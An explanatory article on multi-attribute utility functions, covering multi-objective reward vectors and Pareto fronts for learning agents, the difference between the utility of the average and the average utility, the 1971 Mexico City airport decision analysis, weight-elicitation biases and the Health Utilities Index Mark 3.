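# Multi-attribute utility functions: how an agent with several competing objectives chooses a policy

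## Attributes, policies and the value of a policy as a vector

A multi-attribute utility function assigns a single number to an outcome described by several measures, called attributes. The attributes of a new airport might include cost, noise and travel time; those of a medical treatment might include its effectiveness and side effects. When two options are each better in some respect, neither is obviously better overall, but their utilities can be compared directly. Decision analysts developed these functions for people and organisations facing hard choices. Machine learning researchers have since adopted them for software agents, which make such choices repeatedly and receive a separate reward for each of their designers' objectives.

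Suppose a person has two job offers. Job A pays $60,000 a year with 25 days of leave, and job B pays $66,000 with 15 days. The person could easily reject a job C that paid $58,000 with 20 days, because A is better on both counts. Choosing between A and B is harder. B offers $6,000 more for ten fewer days, so the choice depends on whether this person would give up more or less than $600 for a day off. At $800 a day, the utility function is u = salary + 800 × days, which gives A 80,000 and B 78,000. At $400 a day, B wins. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, also uses salary and vacation, and notes that more of both settles the choice at once, while more of one and less of the other takes some thought. Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, treat the harder comparison as the normal one. Discarding options like job C may shorten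 the list, but it seldom leaves one option that is best on every count.

The function in the job example is a weighted sum, or linear utility, which multiplies each attribute by a fixed weight and adds the results. It values the first day of leave as much as the thirtieth, which may not match the person's preferences. Other functions let the attributes interact. For example, Abbas gives a formula for the value of a peanut butter and jelly sandwich in which the best amount of peanut butter depends on the amount of jelly, and adding more of an ingredient eventually lowers the value.

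With certain outcomes only the order of the numbers matters. Squaring both jobs' utilities would leave A ahead of B. Under uncertainty, squaring can change the decision. Compare an outcome worth 5 for sure with a coin toss between outcomes worth 2 and 7. The toss averages 4.5 and loses. After squaring, it averages 26.5 against 25 and wins. Abbas therefore keeps two terms apart: a value function only has to put certain outcomes in the right order, while the numbers of a utility function must still mean something when someone averages them over a gamble. Analysts build such a function from a person's answers to questions about trade-offs and gambles. (In the literature on learning agents "value function" means something else, the average reward that a way of behaving brings in.)

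### The loop of context, action and reward

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *IMO3*, describe an agent with several objectives in a form simple enough to work through by hand. "Objective" is the usual word for an attribute when an agent receives a reward for it. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, uses "objective" for the aim and "attribute" for the scale that measures how far someone has achieved it, but each objective has its own scale, so there are as many attributes as objectives.

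Each round starts with a context x, which is whatever the agent observes before it acts. Contexts arrive at random, with fixed probabilities that the agent cannot influence. The agent then draws an action a from its policy, written π(·|x). A policy is a rule that gives, for each context, a probability for each available action; the dot stands for all the actions at once. The agent then receives a reward vector r with d entries, one per objective. The reward is also partly random, since the same article shown to the same sort of reader can get a click on one visit and none on the next.

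The value of the policy is the average reward vector it produces:

V(π) = E[r], or written out, V(π) = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π(a|x) E[r | x, a].

V(π) combines three nested averages. The innermost, E[r | x, a], averages over the randomness in the reward for a given context x and action a. The middle one averages over actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and the outer one averages over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. The agent controls only the middle average. Since r has d entries, V(π) does too, and the entry Vᵢ(π) is the average reward on objective i.

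Suppose a website recommends one article per visit, and its owners want clicks but also want readers to see a diversity of subjects. Action a shows something close to what the visitor usually reads, and action b shows something unfamiliar. Context x1 is a visit from a phone and x2 a visit from a computer. The average rewards, clicks first and diversity second, are these:

| Context | Probability | Action a | Action b |
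|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.6 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| x2 | 0.4 | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.9) |

Consider a policy that picks a with probability 0.5 in x1 and with probability 0.25 in x2. In x1 it earns halfway between the two vectors, (0.6, 0.4). In x2 it earns 0.25 × (0.5, 0.1) + 0.75 × (0.3, 0.9) = (0.35, 0.70). Weighting the contexts gives

V = 0.6 × (0.6, 0.4) + 0.4 × (0.35, 0.70) = (0.50, 0.52).

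To judge the policy from this pair of numbers, the owners need a utility function. Suppose theirs is a weighted sum with 0.7 on clicks and 0.3 on diversity. The policy then scores 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.52 = 0.506. Finding the best policy is easy here because the owners can choose the best action in each context separately. In x1, action a is worth 0.62 and b 0.46. In x2, a is worth 0.38 and b 0.48. So the best policy takes a in x1 and b in x2, without randomising.

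| Policy | Value vector | Utility at weights (0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| a in both contexts | (0.68, 0.16) | 0.524 |
| a in x1, b in x2 | (0.60, 0.48) | 0.564 |
| b in x1, a in x2 | (0.44, 0.40) | 0.428 |
| b in both contexts | (0.36, 0.72) | 0.468 |
| a with probability 0.5 in x1 and 0.25 in x2 | (0.50, 0.52) | 0.506 |

### Probabilities over actions, priorities among objectives

In the formulation of Wang and colleagues, a policy has one entry for each action. With K actions, it gives K probabilities in each context, and they add up to 1. The weights of the utility function set the priorities among objectives. It is easy to confuse a list of numbers for actions with a list for objectives, and Ross does so in *Multi-Attribute Utility*, a University of British Columbia course page that summarises their work. The page describes the policy as a vector in which "each term in a vector corresponds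 with an objective", and says that the policy determines which objective comes first when they conflict.

The mistake is easy to make in the website example because it has two actions and two objectives. If the site had a third article to choose from, the policy would need three probabilities per context, but the value vector would still have two entries. If the site instead had a third objective, such as income from subscriptions, the value vector would have three entries, while the policy would still have two probabilities per context. Many authors add to the confusion by making the weights add up to 1, so that a list of weights looks exactly like a list of probabilities.

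The best policy depends on both the owners' weights and the available rewards. A site that always plays a can reasonably be described as putting clicks first, but neither the weights nor the rewards can be inferred from its policy alone. For example, any weight on clicks between 0.5 and 0.8 leads to the same best policy, a in x1 and b in x2. The best policy can also change while the weights stay at 0.7 and 0.3. If the diversity reward for b in x2 fell from 0.9 to 0.5, b would be worth 0.36 there and a, at 0.38, would become the better choice.

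Keeping the estimates for each objective separate from the utility function makes it easier to find out why an agent chose badly. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that breaks a vase. If its designers have combined everything into one reward, they can explain the choice only by saying that swerving would have lowered the total by some figure, such as 3.451. With separate objectives, the owner might learn from the record that swerving would have nearly eliminated the danger to the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then ask whether the estimate about the dog was wrong or the utility function gave the dog too much weight, since each fault needs a different repair. Hayes and colleagues add that engineers who write a single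 reward are guessing at the preferences of the people entitled to make the decision, such as a government in the case of a reservoir. Wang and colleagues address this problem by treating the weights as unknown and learning them by questioning the designer.

### What dominance settles and what it leaves open

Some policies can be ruled out without a utility function. One vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good in every entry and better in at least one. In the website example, (0.60, 0.48) dominates (0.44, 0.40), so a site that plays b in x1 and a in x2 could get more clicks and more diversity from another policy. Job A dominates job C in the same way. The Pareto front is the set of policies whose value vectors are not dominated by that of any other policy.

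Dominance cannot rank (0.60, 0.48) against (0.50, 0.52), because the first brings more clicks and the second more diversity. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe this as the basic difference from problems with one reward, where a single number orders all policies from worst to best. Vectors order policies only partially, which leaves many pairs unranked until someone adds information about priorities.

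Even so, (0.50, 0.52) is not on the Pareto front. None of the other four policies in the table dominates it, but the table leaves out almost all possible policies. In x1, switching from b to a raises clicks by 0.4 and lowers diversity by 0.4. In x2, the same switch raises clicks by only 0.2 and lowers diversity by 0.8, so the loss of diversity per unit of clicks gained is four times as large. The policy plays a half the time in x1 and a quarter of the time in x2. If it always played b in x2 and played a with probability 0.75 in x1, its value would be (0.54, 0.54), which is better on both objectives. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) contains a similar case with five actions. No action dominates another, but randomised policies over the other actions dominate two of the five, so those two are on the front only when randomised policies are left out of the comparison.

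The full front of the example follows from those prices. It starts at (0.36, 0.72), where the site always plays b. It runs in a straight line to (0.60, 0.48) as a becomes more likely in x1, and then drops steeply to (0.68, 0.16) as a becomes more likely in x2 as well. That is an infinite number of policies, and some person or some formula still has to pick one. If the owners' utility is a weighted sum, three policies are enough to cover every case: b everywhere when clicks carry less than half the weight, a in x1 only when they carry between 0.5 and 0.8, and a everywhere above that. (At exactly 0.5 or 0.8 there are ties.)

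In practice, stakeholders often choose the policy together. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes how engineers at Pinterest, the image-sharing service, use a reward vector with two entries for its home feed, one of them for "repins", where a user saves an image. They vary a single setting that shifts weight between the entries, record the results of each resulting policy, and give the estimated Pareto front to the stakeholders, who choose from it. Roijers and colleagues argue that a person who selects one policy from a set is applying a utility function, even if it is only in their head. Both they and Hayes and colleagues therefore object to treating the Pareto front as the answer by definition. They would first ask what is known about the user's utility, since even a little knowledge, such as that it is a weighted sum, can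 greatly reduce the set of candidates.

### Runs of many steps

In the website model, today's recommendation has no effect on who visits next. In many other problems, the agent's actions affect what it faces later. For example, the operators of a dam on a lake decide each day how much water to release. Releasing water in winter leaves less for the irrigation season, but holding it back raises the risk of a flood. Hayes and colleagues use this as one of their main examples, with irrigation, flood protection and hydropower among the objectives. In such problems, the agent's observation before it acts is called a state, because the agent's own actions help determine which state comes next. The standard model is a multi-objective Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state given the present state and action, and a reward vector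 at every step.

The rewards of one run add up to its return. If the run has no fixed end, the sum usually discounts later rewards, multiplying the reward vector at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9 and the rewards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the return is (1 + 0.81, 0.9 + 0.81) = (1.81, 1.71). Here both objectives have the same discount factor and remain separate entries. The value vector of a policy is its expected return, V(π) = E[R], and the definitions of dominance and the Pareto front stay the same. The website example is the special case in which a run lasts one step.

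Some researchers doubt that any of this is necessary. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single scalar reward. The sceptics have a good case when the utility function is a weighted sum with known weights. An engineer can then use the weights to turn each reward vector into a single number as it arrives, and ordinary methods for one reward will find the right policy. Roijers and colleagues reply that the weights are often unknown when the policy has to be computed. In their example, a transport system must balance delays against pollution, but the cost of pollution depends on the price of tradable credits, which changes from day to day. In other cases, such as a railway line that would spoil a view, a committee may never agree on a weight. And if the utility function isn't linear, applying it to the reward at each step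 and adding up the results can give a different answer from applying it to the total reward.

### The utility of the average and the average utility

The return of a run is random, so it has to be averaged over runs. When the utility function is non-linear, the result can depend on whether the averaging comes before or after the function is applied. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) therefore say that any decision between value vectors requires both a utility function and a criterion for when to apply it. Two such criteria are widely used.

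The utility of the average, u(E[R]), is the utility function applied to the average of the return vectors. It is called scalarised expected returns (SER). To scalarise a vector is to turn it into one number.

To compute the average utility, E[u(R)], we apply the utility function to the outcome of each run and then average the results. This quantity is called the expected scalarised returns (ESR).

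For a weighted sum plus a constant c, two lines show that they are the same:

u(E[R]) = w₁E[R₁] + … + w_dE[R_d] + c

= E[w₁R₁ + … + w_dR_d + c] = E[u(R)].

The second line follows from the first because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The website's owners could therefore score policies at 0.564 and 0.506 without saying which criterion they meant. *AETDICE* (2026) makes the same observation for runs of many steps, and adds that users of SER typically choose a concave function, one with diminishing returns, to favour balance between the objectives.

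With other utility functions, the two criteria can favor different policies. Roijers and colleagues give an example, simplified here by leaving out its repeated and discounted rewards. A risky action leads to (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, a safe action always leads to (1, 1), and the utility function multiplies the two entries. The risky action's average outcome is (1.5, 1.5), so it is better by the utility of the average, with 2.25 against 1 for the safe action. But every run of the risky action has a zero in one entry, so its average utility is 0, and the safe action is better by that criterion because its average utility is 1.

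Because (1.5, 1.5) dominates (1, 1), discarding every policy with a dominated value vector would discard the policy with the highest average utility. This would happen even if we added a tenth of the sum of the entries to the utility, so that more of either objective always increased it. The safe action would still have the higher average utility, 1.2 to 0.3, so the zeros in the product are not the cause. Eliminating policies by their value vectors is safe for the utility of the average, provided more of each objective is always better. For average utility, it needs a separate justification, which exists when the utility is a weighted sum but not when it is a product.

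The right criterion depends on whether the user cares about the overall result of many runs or the result of each one. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, recommend the utility of the average when the same policy will run many times and the balance over all the runs matters, and average utility when each run has to strike its own balance. Mertens and colleagues contrast a company that processes large numbers of videos a day, and cares about its average power use and delay, with a patient who will go through a treatment once. According to Hayes and colleagues, the choice can even depend on one's employer, because early days can make up for late ones if a commuter has flexible hours, but not if the commuter is fined for every late arrival.

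The two criteria give closer values as the number of runs grows. If the agent takes the gamble above n times and we apply the product to the average outcome of those runs, the expected utility is 2.25 × (1 − 1/n), which is zero for one run, 1.125 for two and 2.025 for ten. With two or more runs, the gamble beats the safe action. The utility of the average can therefore be seen as the limit of average utility when outcomes pool over very many runs, which makes it a poor guide for an agent that gets only one run.

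Classical utility theory supports maximising average utility. For Keeney, part of the purpose of a multi-attribute utility function is that the best alternative under uncertainty is the one with the highest expected utility. Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Unidimensional Utility Theory*, state the same rule for a single attribute. Abbas derives it for any number of attributes from five rules of consistent choice, and warns that anyone who maximises some other measure must be breaking one of them. In the example, maximising the utility of the average breaks these rules if the person cares about the outcomes of single runs. It rates the coin toss between (3, 0) and (0, 3) at 2.25 and each of the two outcomes at zero, so a person would prefer the coin toss to either of its possible outcomes.

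Much of the work on learning agents nevertheless uses the utility of the average (SER). Roijers and colleagues called it standard in 2013 and knew of no work on multi-objective decision processes that used average utility instead. Methods for average utility have appeared since, but Mertens and colleagues still describe SER as perhaps the most prevalent approach. Hayes and colleagues found that average utility is the more common criterion in game theory.

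One advantage of the utility of the average is that it can be computed from the value vector alone. Average utility generally requires more information. Pinterest's engineers cap each reward at 1, so each entry is either 0 or 1 on a given request. Suppose the website does the same, and action a in context x1 still has an average reward of (0.8, 0.2). If the utility is the product of the entries, the utility of the average is 0.16. The average utility is the probability that a visit earns both rewards, which could be 0.2 if the diversity reward comes only with a click, or 0 if the two never occur together. Both cases are consistent with averages of 0.8 and 0.2.

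## The Mexico City airport study: building a utility function over six attributes

In 1971 Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to recommend to the president how to develop Mexico City's airports for the rest of the century. The ministry wanted to close the existing airport, which the growing city had surrounded, and build a new one at Zumpango, forty kilometres to the north. *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney, 1973) describes the analysis that followed and calls its use of a multi-attribute utility function to aid an important policy decision unique. Two ministry officials, F. J. Jauffred and F. Dovali, directed the work that summer. *Airport Development for Mexico City* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993) reports that the three consultants, Keeney, Raiffa and Richard de Neufville of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent a total of 50 working days on it.

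The strategies differed in which kinds of aircraft (domestic, international, military) would use which airport. The analysts judged them on six attributes, using the preferences of one person, the Director of Airports. Sicherman re-ran the case at MIT under Keeney's supervision in *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Using Multiattribute Utility Functions* (1975). His printouts give each attribute's range and scaling constant k, which acts as a weight.

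| Attribute | Measure | Worst | Best | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Millions of pesos | 4,000 | 500 | 0.48 |
| Capacity | Aircraft movements an hour in 1975, 1985 and 1995 | 50, 80, 100 | 130, 200, 250 | 0.60 |
| Access | Minutes to and from the airport | 90 | 12 | 0.10 |
| Safety | People killed or seriously injured per accident | 1,000 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Displacement | People who have to move | 250,000 | 2,500 | 0.18 |
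| Noise | Thousands of people under heavy noise | 1,500 | 2 | 0.18 |

The printout gives no unit for noise, but it is probably thousands. Capacity has its own small utility function, which combines the capacities at the three dates into a single number for use in the main function.

Each strategy's cost and the number of people it would displace were uncertain, so the analysts used the fractile method to obtain a probability distribution for each attribute under each strategy. In this method, the respondent names a value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall below, then divides the range on each side in the same way, and so on. Each strategy is then a gamble over vectors x = (x₁, …, x₆), scored by its expected utility, E[u(x)]. This is the average utility (ESR) from the previous section, which suits a city that will make the decision once.

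The remaining step is to determine the function u. Even with only five levels for each of the six attributes, there are 15,625 possible outcomes, too many to ask the director about individually. The analyst instead tests whether the director's preferences are regular enough to split u into one function per attribute.

### Three kinds of independence

Two attributes are *preferentially independent* of the others if the trade-offs between them stay the same whatever the levels of the others. One of Sicherman's comparisons is between an airport with 800 casualties per accident that costs 1,000 million pesos and one with 300 casualties per accident that costs 2,500 million. Suppose the director finds these equally good when both airports are quiet and quick to reach. To test for preferential independence, we ask whether the director would still find them equally good if both were noisy and ninety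 minutes away.

*Utility independence* concerns gambles on a single attribute. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the access time is 12 or 90 minutes. The average is 51 minutes, but in Sicherman's example 62 minutes for sure is just as good as the toss, so the person would accept eleven extra minutes to avoid the risk. Access time is utility independent of the other attributes if the answer is still 62 however expensive or dangerous the airport is. The answer also gives a point on the utility curve for access time. If 90 minutes has utility 0 and 12 minutes has utility 1, then 62 minutes has utility 0.5. Sicherman's program draws an exponential curve through the three points, which puts 51 minutes at 0.64.

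Under the strictest condition, *additive independence*, preferences depend only on the probabilities for each attribute separately, not on which levels occur together. A person can test it by comparing two coin tosses. The first gives either the best level of all six attributes or the worst level of all six. The second gives either the best cost, capacity and access with the worst safety, displacement and noise, or the reverse. Each attribute has an even chance of its best or worst level in both tosses, so someone whose preferences satisfied the condition would be indifferent. The constants in the table imply a clear preference for the second toss, with an expected utility of 0.72 against 0.50, because it cannot produce an airport that is bad in every way.

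Real preferences sometimes fail these tests. Sicherman describes a study by Grochow of what users want from a shared computer, where the attributes were the percentage of successful logins and the response times to small and large requests. A better chance of logging in is worth little if the computer then barely responds, so the value of availability depended on response time. In other cases, a test fails because someone chose the attributes badly. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes how planners at Woodward-Clyde, an engineering consultancy, listed twelve attributes of a successful firm. When they checked for preferential independence, they found that one, the ability to attract investment from shareholders, repeated what retained earnings and pay already measured, so they dropped it.

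### The formulas that independence allows

Let u and each single-attribute function uᵢ run from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. Keeney states the main theorem for three or more attributes. Suppose that one attribute is utility independent of the rest, and that each pair containing it is preferentially independent of the rest. Then u must take one of two forms. The additive form is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ,

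and the multiplicative form is

1 + Ku = Π(1 + K kᵢuᵢ),

where Π means that the brackets for all the attributes are multiplied together. The constant K is not a further judgement. Setting every attribute to its best level gives 1 + K = Π(1 + K kᵢ), and this equation fixes K once the kᵢ are known. If the kᵢ add up to 1, the additive form holds. If they add up to less than 1, K is positive, and if they add up to more, K lies between −1 and 0.

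The case of two attributes shows where the product comes from. Suppose each is utility independent of the other, and hold attribute 2 at some level. Preferences among gambles on attribute 1 are the same there as at any other level, and two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero point and unit. So u is a straight-line function of u₁, though its intercept and slope may depend on attribute 2. By the same argument u is a straight-line function of u₂. Any function with both properties has the form

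u = a + bu₁ + cu₂ + du₁u₂.

The utilities at the four corners determine the coefficients. With both attributes at their worst, u is 0, so a = 0. With only attribute 1 at its best, u is k₁, so b = k₁, and likewise c = k₂. With both at their best, u is 1, so d = 1 − k₁ − k₂. Writing d as Kk₁k₂ gives the multiplicative formula.

Take k₁ = 0.5 and k₂ = 0.3. Then d = 0.2, K = 0.2/(0.5 × 0.3) = 4/3, and

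u = 0.5u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂.

The last term makes the two attributes complements, meaning that improving one adds more utility when the other is at a better level. Raising attribute 1 from worst to best adds 0.5 if attribute 2 is at its worst and 0.7 if it is at its best. If the constants were 0.7 and 0.6, the last coefficient would be −0.3 and the attributes would be substitutes. The same improvement would then add 0.7 with attribute 2 at its worst and only 0.4 with it at its best.

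With more attributes, utility independence alone leaves a separate coefficient for every group of attributes that can interact. This is the multilinear form, which for three attributes is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k₁₂u₁u₂ + k₁₃u₁u₃ + k₂₃u₂u₃ + k₁₂₃u₁u₂u₃.

Preferential independence means that these coefficients cannot be chosen independently of one another. The trade-off between attributes 1 and 2 depends on how much u gains from a small increase in u₁ compared with one in u₂. In the multiplicative form, the bracket for attribute 3 multiplies both gains, so it cancels out of the comparison. If the coefficients could vary freely, the bracket generally would not cancel, and the trade-off would change with the level of attribute 3.

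The multilinear form is more flexible, but someone has to value every combination of best and worst attribute levels except the two that the scale sets at 0 and 1. Three attributes have six such combinations and six attributes have 62, whereas the multiplicative form needs only one constant per attribute. Keeney describes an early use by Yntema and Klem, who asked twenty US Air Force pilots how safe it was to land under different combinations of cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They fitted a multilinear function to each pilot's answers, then had the pilot choose between forty pairs of situations. They judged the agreement between these choices and the function's ranking satisfactory. For four or more attributes, Keeney considers only the additive and multiplicative forms practical. Sicherman's remedy for the shared computer was to combine the two response times in a separate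 small function and put the result into the main one, as the airport analysts had done with capacity. This adds one constant, which is enough to let the value of a login depend on response time.

The additive form adds up the utilities uᵢ, which may be curved, while the weighted sum of the previous section adds up the attributes themselves. For example, the toss between access times of 12 and 90 minutes has an average outcome of 51 minutes. The utility of 51 minutes is 0.64, but the average utility of the toss is 0.5. So the utility of the average outcome can differ from the average utility even when the attributes do not interact.

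When outcomes are certain, the theorem's full assumptions aren't necessary. Keeney mentions a school district where Roche assessed how nine officials valued results in four subjects. Preferential independence between the pairs of subjects was enough to justify an additive value function, though not a utility function.

### Six attributes in one number

The airport study's scaling constants add up to 1.89, which is more than 1, so K is negative (−0.877) and the attributes are substitutes. Raising capacity from worst to best adds 0.60 to utility when the other five attributes are at their worst, but only 0.16 when they are at their best.

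One of Sicherman's test options has the best cost, capacity and access and the worst safety, displacement and noise. Attributes at their worst have uᵢ = 0 and contribute a bracket of 1, so only three brackets matter:

1 − 0.877u = (1 − 0.877 × 0.48)(1 − 0.877 × 0.60)(1 − 0.877 × 0.10) = 0.579 × 0.474 × 0.912 = 0.250.

The option with excellent results on three attributes and failures on the other three has a utility of 0.855, while an option with every attribute halfway between its worst and best level scores 0.841. Sicherman then switched to the additive form, scaling the constants down proportionally so that they summed to 1. This reversed the order, with 0.679 for the halfway option and 0.624 for the lopsided one. When attributes are substitutes, three excellent results already provide most of the available utility, so failures on the other three reduce it relatively little. In the additive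 form, excellent results on some attributes don't soften the loss from failures on others.

This bears on a common defence of simple models. Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, point out that additive functions approximate other forms rather well as long as more of each attribute is always better, or always worse. That is a good reason to start with one. But the two airport options were only 0.014 apart under the multiplicative form, and an approximation can be good on the whole and still get a close decision wrong. (At that distance a modest error in the constants could do the same.)

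The analysts also assumed that the uncertainties about the six attributes were independent of one another. The average of a product is then the product of the averages, so

1 + K E[u] = Π(1 + K kᵢE[uᵢ]),

and the computer needs only the average utility of each attribute. The assumption matters more than it may seem to. In the example with k₁ = 0.5 and k₂ = 0.3, let each attribute have an even chance of its best and worst level. The expected utility is 0.45 if they vary independently, 0.50 if they always turn out well or badly together, and 0.40 if one is good whenever the other is bad. For substitutes the order is the other way round. Faster growth in traffic than anyone expected could plausibly bring both more noise and slower journeys to the airport, and with a negative K the assumption of independence would flatter a strategy exposed to that risk.

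### Questions that fix the weights

Keeney and Sicherman (1975), in *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives*, describe two kinds of question for finding the constants. In the lottery question for capacity, the director compares a certain airport, with the best capacity and the worst level of everything else, to a gamble with probability p of the best level on all six attributes and probability 1 − p of the worst on all six. The director then gives the p that makes the two equally good. The certain airport has utility k, the constant for capacity, by definition, and the gamble has expected utility p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the director's answer equals k. The value of 0.60 in the table corresponds to a director who would need a 60 per cent chance of the best level on all six attributes to find the gamble as good as the certain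 airport.

A trade-off question involves no probabilities. Starting with cost and noise both at their worst, the analyst asks how far cost would have to fall for the saving to be as good as taking noise from its worst level to its best. If the answer is a cost with a utility of 0.375, and the constant for cost is 0.48, then the constant for noise is 0.48 × 0.375 = 0.18. The other attributes can be at any level, as long as each is the same on both sides. Analysts commonly use a lottery question for the largest constant and trade-off questions for the rest. The airport study used lottery questions throughout and trade-off questions as a check.

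Sicherman admits that both kinds of question are hard to answer well because they use the extreme levels. Few people have a settled view about an airport that costs 4,000 million pesos, lies ninety minutes away and displaces a quarter of a million people. His program accepts comparisons between more ordinary levels and calculates the constants from them. The pair with 800 and 300 casualties implied constants within 3 per cent of those already in use, and a separate check put the ratio of the cost constant to the safety constant at 1.40, compared with 1.37 in the table. The program also lists combinations that have equal utility. With the other attributes fixed, 500 casualties per accident at a cost of 2,500 million pesos is as good as 400 at 2,716 million. A director can object to a trade-off of 216 million pesos for 100 fewer casualties much more easily than to a constant of 0.35.

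The person still has to name exact points of indifference, whereas the methods for a news recommender need only accept-or-reject answers. Someone who would never give up any safety for any saving could not name such a point, and that case belongs with strict priorities. Keeney was fairly optimistic about everyone else. He had assessed the preferences of the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the attributes were the percentage of requests that the blood bank could not meet and the percentage of blood that went out of date. The nurse had an arts degree and no scientific training, and the questioning went smoothly. Keeney came to suspect that willingness to think hard about consequences matters more than a quantitative education.

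A constant describes the value of going from the worst level of an attribute to the best, so it can't be interpreted without the range. The person in the earlier example valued a day of leave at $800 and had to choose between $60,000 with 25 days and $66,000 with 15. Across these offers salary varies by $6,000 and leave by ten days, worth $8,000, so the weights are 0.43 for salary and 0.57 for leave. If a third offer of $90,000 with 15 days is added, salary varies by $30,000 and the weights become 0.79 and 0.21, even though the person's preferences haven't changed. Anyone who kept the old weights on the new range would value a day of leave at $4,000.

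### How people misstate weights

When Woodward-Clyde's planning committee first weighted its twelve attributes in 1972, it didn't explicitly consider their ranges. Keeney lists this first among the exercise's shortcomings. The committee gave a weight of 0.09 to increases in base pay, on a range from 0 to 20 per cent a year. If the range had been 0 to 10 per cent, the weight should have been roughly half as large relative to the others, but a committee member who asked only how important pay is would have had no reason to change it.

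Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested this by varying the ranges that people saw and comparing the change in their weights with the change that consistency required. People did not adjust their judgements of importance properly. This finding counts most against methods in which people rate importance directly, because they can do so without looking at the range.

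Splitting an attribute causes a different error. If the parts of an objective cover exactly what the whole did, their weights should add up to the old weight. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the same three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes. People gave an objective significantly more weight when it was described in more detail, and did so under several weighting methods. Whoever draws up the list of attributes can therefore influence the result without setting any weights. Woodward-Clyde's planners considered replacing base pay with three attributes, one for each of three grades of staff. If each had received half of the original weight of 0.09, the total weight on pay would have risen to 0.135.

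The analysts' main reply is to ask lottery and trade-off questions instead of asking how important each attribute is. These questions state the worst and best levels, so a change of range changes the question. An analyst can also divide the weight from the top down, as Woodward-Clyde did when it gave half to financial growth and half to professional capabilities before dividing each half further. Splitting one branch into more attributes then doesn't change its total weight, though that total still depends on how someone drew the tree. The analyst can also ask more questions than the formula needs and look for contradictions, or vary the constants to see whether the preferred option changes.

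Winterfeldt and Fischer acknowledge a limit to these checks. A rigorous test of the independence conditions would require people to rank complicated alternatives consistently, and the method is used because they can't. So the only support for the conditions is a person's answers to a few simple questions and their willingness to accept what those answers imply. Even so, Woodward-Clyde's directors thought the flawed weights of 1972 were a big improvement on objectives expressed only in words.

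### What happened to the airport

The consultants did not endorse the ministry's plan as it stood. Sandford Borins, who knew Raiffa at Harvard and wrote a dissertation on a similar dispute in Toronto, recalls that Raiffa recommended upgrading the existing airport before making a huge and irrevocable commitment to Zumpango. In the previous section's terms, this is closer to a policy than to a single action, because the later decision can depend on what the city observes in the meantime. Keeney says that, besides the function over six attributes, the team built a second model to evaluate how the government should proceed, which included political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change course. He says this work had a major impact on the ministry's recommendations, but he could not tell how much it had influenced the final decision.

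The government expropriated land at Zumpango in 1974, but local opposition prevented construction, and the state revoked the expropriation in 2001. Meanwhile, the old airport's capacity grew to nearly 40 million passengers a year. Borins regards this outcome as a sign of Raiffa's foresight. It shows the value of keeping options open, but it can't confirm the utility function, because it is only one draw from the probability distributions the analysts assessed.

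The argument over sites continued with much the same attributes. In 2001 the choice was between Texcoco and Tizayuca, and the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that a comparison by the national university found Texcoco to be on average 18 minutes closer to the centre by car. Pilots and air traffic controllers preferred Texcoco, but environmentalists were worried about it. The university measured the attributes but made no recommendation, which would have required someone's trade-offs between them. A later government began building a $13 billion airport at Texcoco, but its successor abandoned the project and opened an airport at Santa Lucía instead.

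The Director of Airports supplied the preferences in 1971, including the constant for displacement. The analysis relied on the director's trade-offs and could not show that the people who stood to lose their homes would have accepted them. Other studies of the period questioned more than one group. Keeney cites work by Krischer on the treatment of cleft lip and palate, which assessed utility functions for 89 clinicians and 30 parents over cost, speech, hearing and appearance, and found little difference between the two groups.

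### A multiplicative function for health

The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 applies preferences from the general public to individual patients. It describes health by eight attributes: vision, hearing, speech, ambulation (the ability to walk), dexterity, emotion, cognition and pain. Five of them have six levels and three have five, which makes 6⁵ × 5³ = 972,000 health states, too many to cover in a survey.

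Feeny, Furlong and colleagues (2002), in *Multiattribute and Single-Attribute Utility Functions for the Health Utilities Index Mark 3 System*, estimated the function from interviews with a random sample of residents of Hamilton, Ontario, aged 16 and over. Respondents placed health states on a rating scale and also answered standard gambles, in which they chose between a certain state of health and a gamble on better or worse ones. The resulting formula is

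u = 1.371 × (b₁ × b₂ × … × b₈) − 0.371,

where each b is a number from a published table and equals 1 when the attribute is at its best level. Perfect health scores 1 and death scores 0.

For example, a person might see well with glasses (b = 0.98), need a stick or other equipment to walk around the neighbourhood (0.86), have moderate pain that prevents a few activities (0.90), and have no other problems. The product is 0.98 × 0.86 × 0.90 = 0.7585, and the utility is 1.371 × 0.7585 − 0.371 = 0.67. With all eight attributes at their worst, the product falls to 0.0087 and the utility to −0.36, so some states score as worse than death.

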